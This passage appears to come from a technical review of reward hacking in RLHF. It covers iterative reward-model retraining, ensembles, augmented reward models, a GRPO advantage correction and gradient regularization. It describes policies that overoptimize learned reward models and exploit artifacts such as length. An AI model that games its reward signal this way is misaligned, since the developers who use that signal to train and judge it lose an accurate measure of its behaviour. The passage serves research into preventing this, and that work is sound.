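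In the first round, the gold score fell sharply beyond about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence with all three ways of choosing the reward model's training data:

- **Pooling:** use the labels from every round.
- **Latest only:** use only the newest labels.
- **Sampling:** draw a fixed number of labels from all the rounds.

In these comparisons, every round restarted the policy from its original version. Pooling gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but it also gave the reward model four times as much data by the last round. The other two approaches used no more data than the first round and still greatly improved on it. This is good evidence that labels on an optimized policy's responses are more useful than the same number of labels on the starting policy's. The size of the improvement may not be typical, though,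 because the first reward model had only 1,000 labelled pairs, about half the minimum that Gao and colleagues found useful.

The team also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or weights was not clearly better than using only the newest one. With 160 million parameters, taking either the mean or the minimum score worked substantially better and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Pooling needs only one reward model during PPO, but training that model takes more compute with every round.

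Restarting the policy each round was important, evidently because a better reward model doesn't undo the damage that an earlier one has done to the policy. Policies that continued from the previous round's version could not recover once they had overoptimized, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Policies that started from a blend of earlier versions improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most still did not recover.

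Improvements became smaller after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. The team also compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards using MMD, the measure that Wang and colleagues use as a penalty. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence. Each new reward model was accurate for the responses it had been trained on, but the policy could still produce responses unlike those. This fits the prediction in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one error sends the policy toward others, although the team didn't track which errors replaced which.

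The gold model both supplied the new labels and defined true quality, so the labels in this experiment were never wrong. With real raters, iteration can correct the reward model's errors about their preferences, but not the raters' own biases.

### Direct comparisons between repairs

Bukharin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of augmentation and ensembles under reinforcement learning. They optimized the same 8-billion-parameter policy against an RRM, an ensemble's mean reward, and that mean minus a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation. They tuned the amount of augmented data for RRM and the penalty strength for the ensemble. Adv-RM did at least as well as every alternative when a gold model was the judge. It was the most stable when they used human preference data and language models judged the results. The team reported the policy results as curves and did not rank RRM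 against the ensembles in the text. They noted that RRM and Adv-RM could be combined but did not try it.

No 2026 study seems to have compared augmentation with ensembles, or combined the two, under PPO or its popular variant GRPO, though a small experiment could easily have escaped notice. The recent comparisons are mostly between methods that estimate uncertainty or limit how the policy changes. One example is Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and calculates each one's advantage A, its score minus the group's average. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The team asks how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse that sign:

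Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h is the response's embedding and h̄ the group's average embedding. They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that two responses are both 2 units from the average embedding and have advantages of 1.0 and 0.2. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the advantages become 0.6 and −0.2, so training now makes the second response less likely even though it scored above average.

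Ono and colleagues tested this method on summarization and instruction following with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. In most settings, it had a higher win rate under the gold model than a variance-penalized ensemble and two other methods designed to prevent reward hacking. None of these baselines used augmented pairs. The method needs only one reward model and doesn't require that model's training data.

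The method probably does little about artifacts that the reward model has learned thoroughly. The score is a linear function of the embedding, so Δ depends only on the direction in which a response differs from its group. Δ is larger when a larger share of that difference affects the score. A strange response would therefore lose influence, while one that stands out mainly for a well-learned artifact, such as length, would keep most of it.

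Other work changes the policy's training without estimating the reward model's uncertainty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one that discourages large gradients. In GRPO experiments with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, this generally worked better than a KL penalty, most clearly when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference policy worked slightly better than the gradient penalty. Developers could use either technique with a reward model trained on augmented pairs, so better control of the policy might also provide part of the benefit attributed to repairing the reward model.
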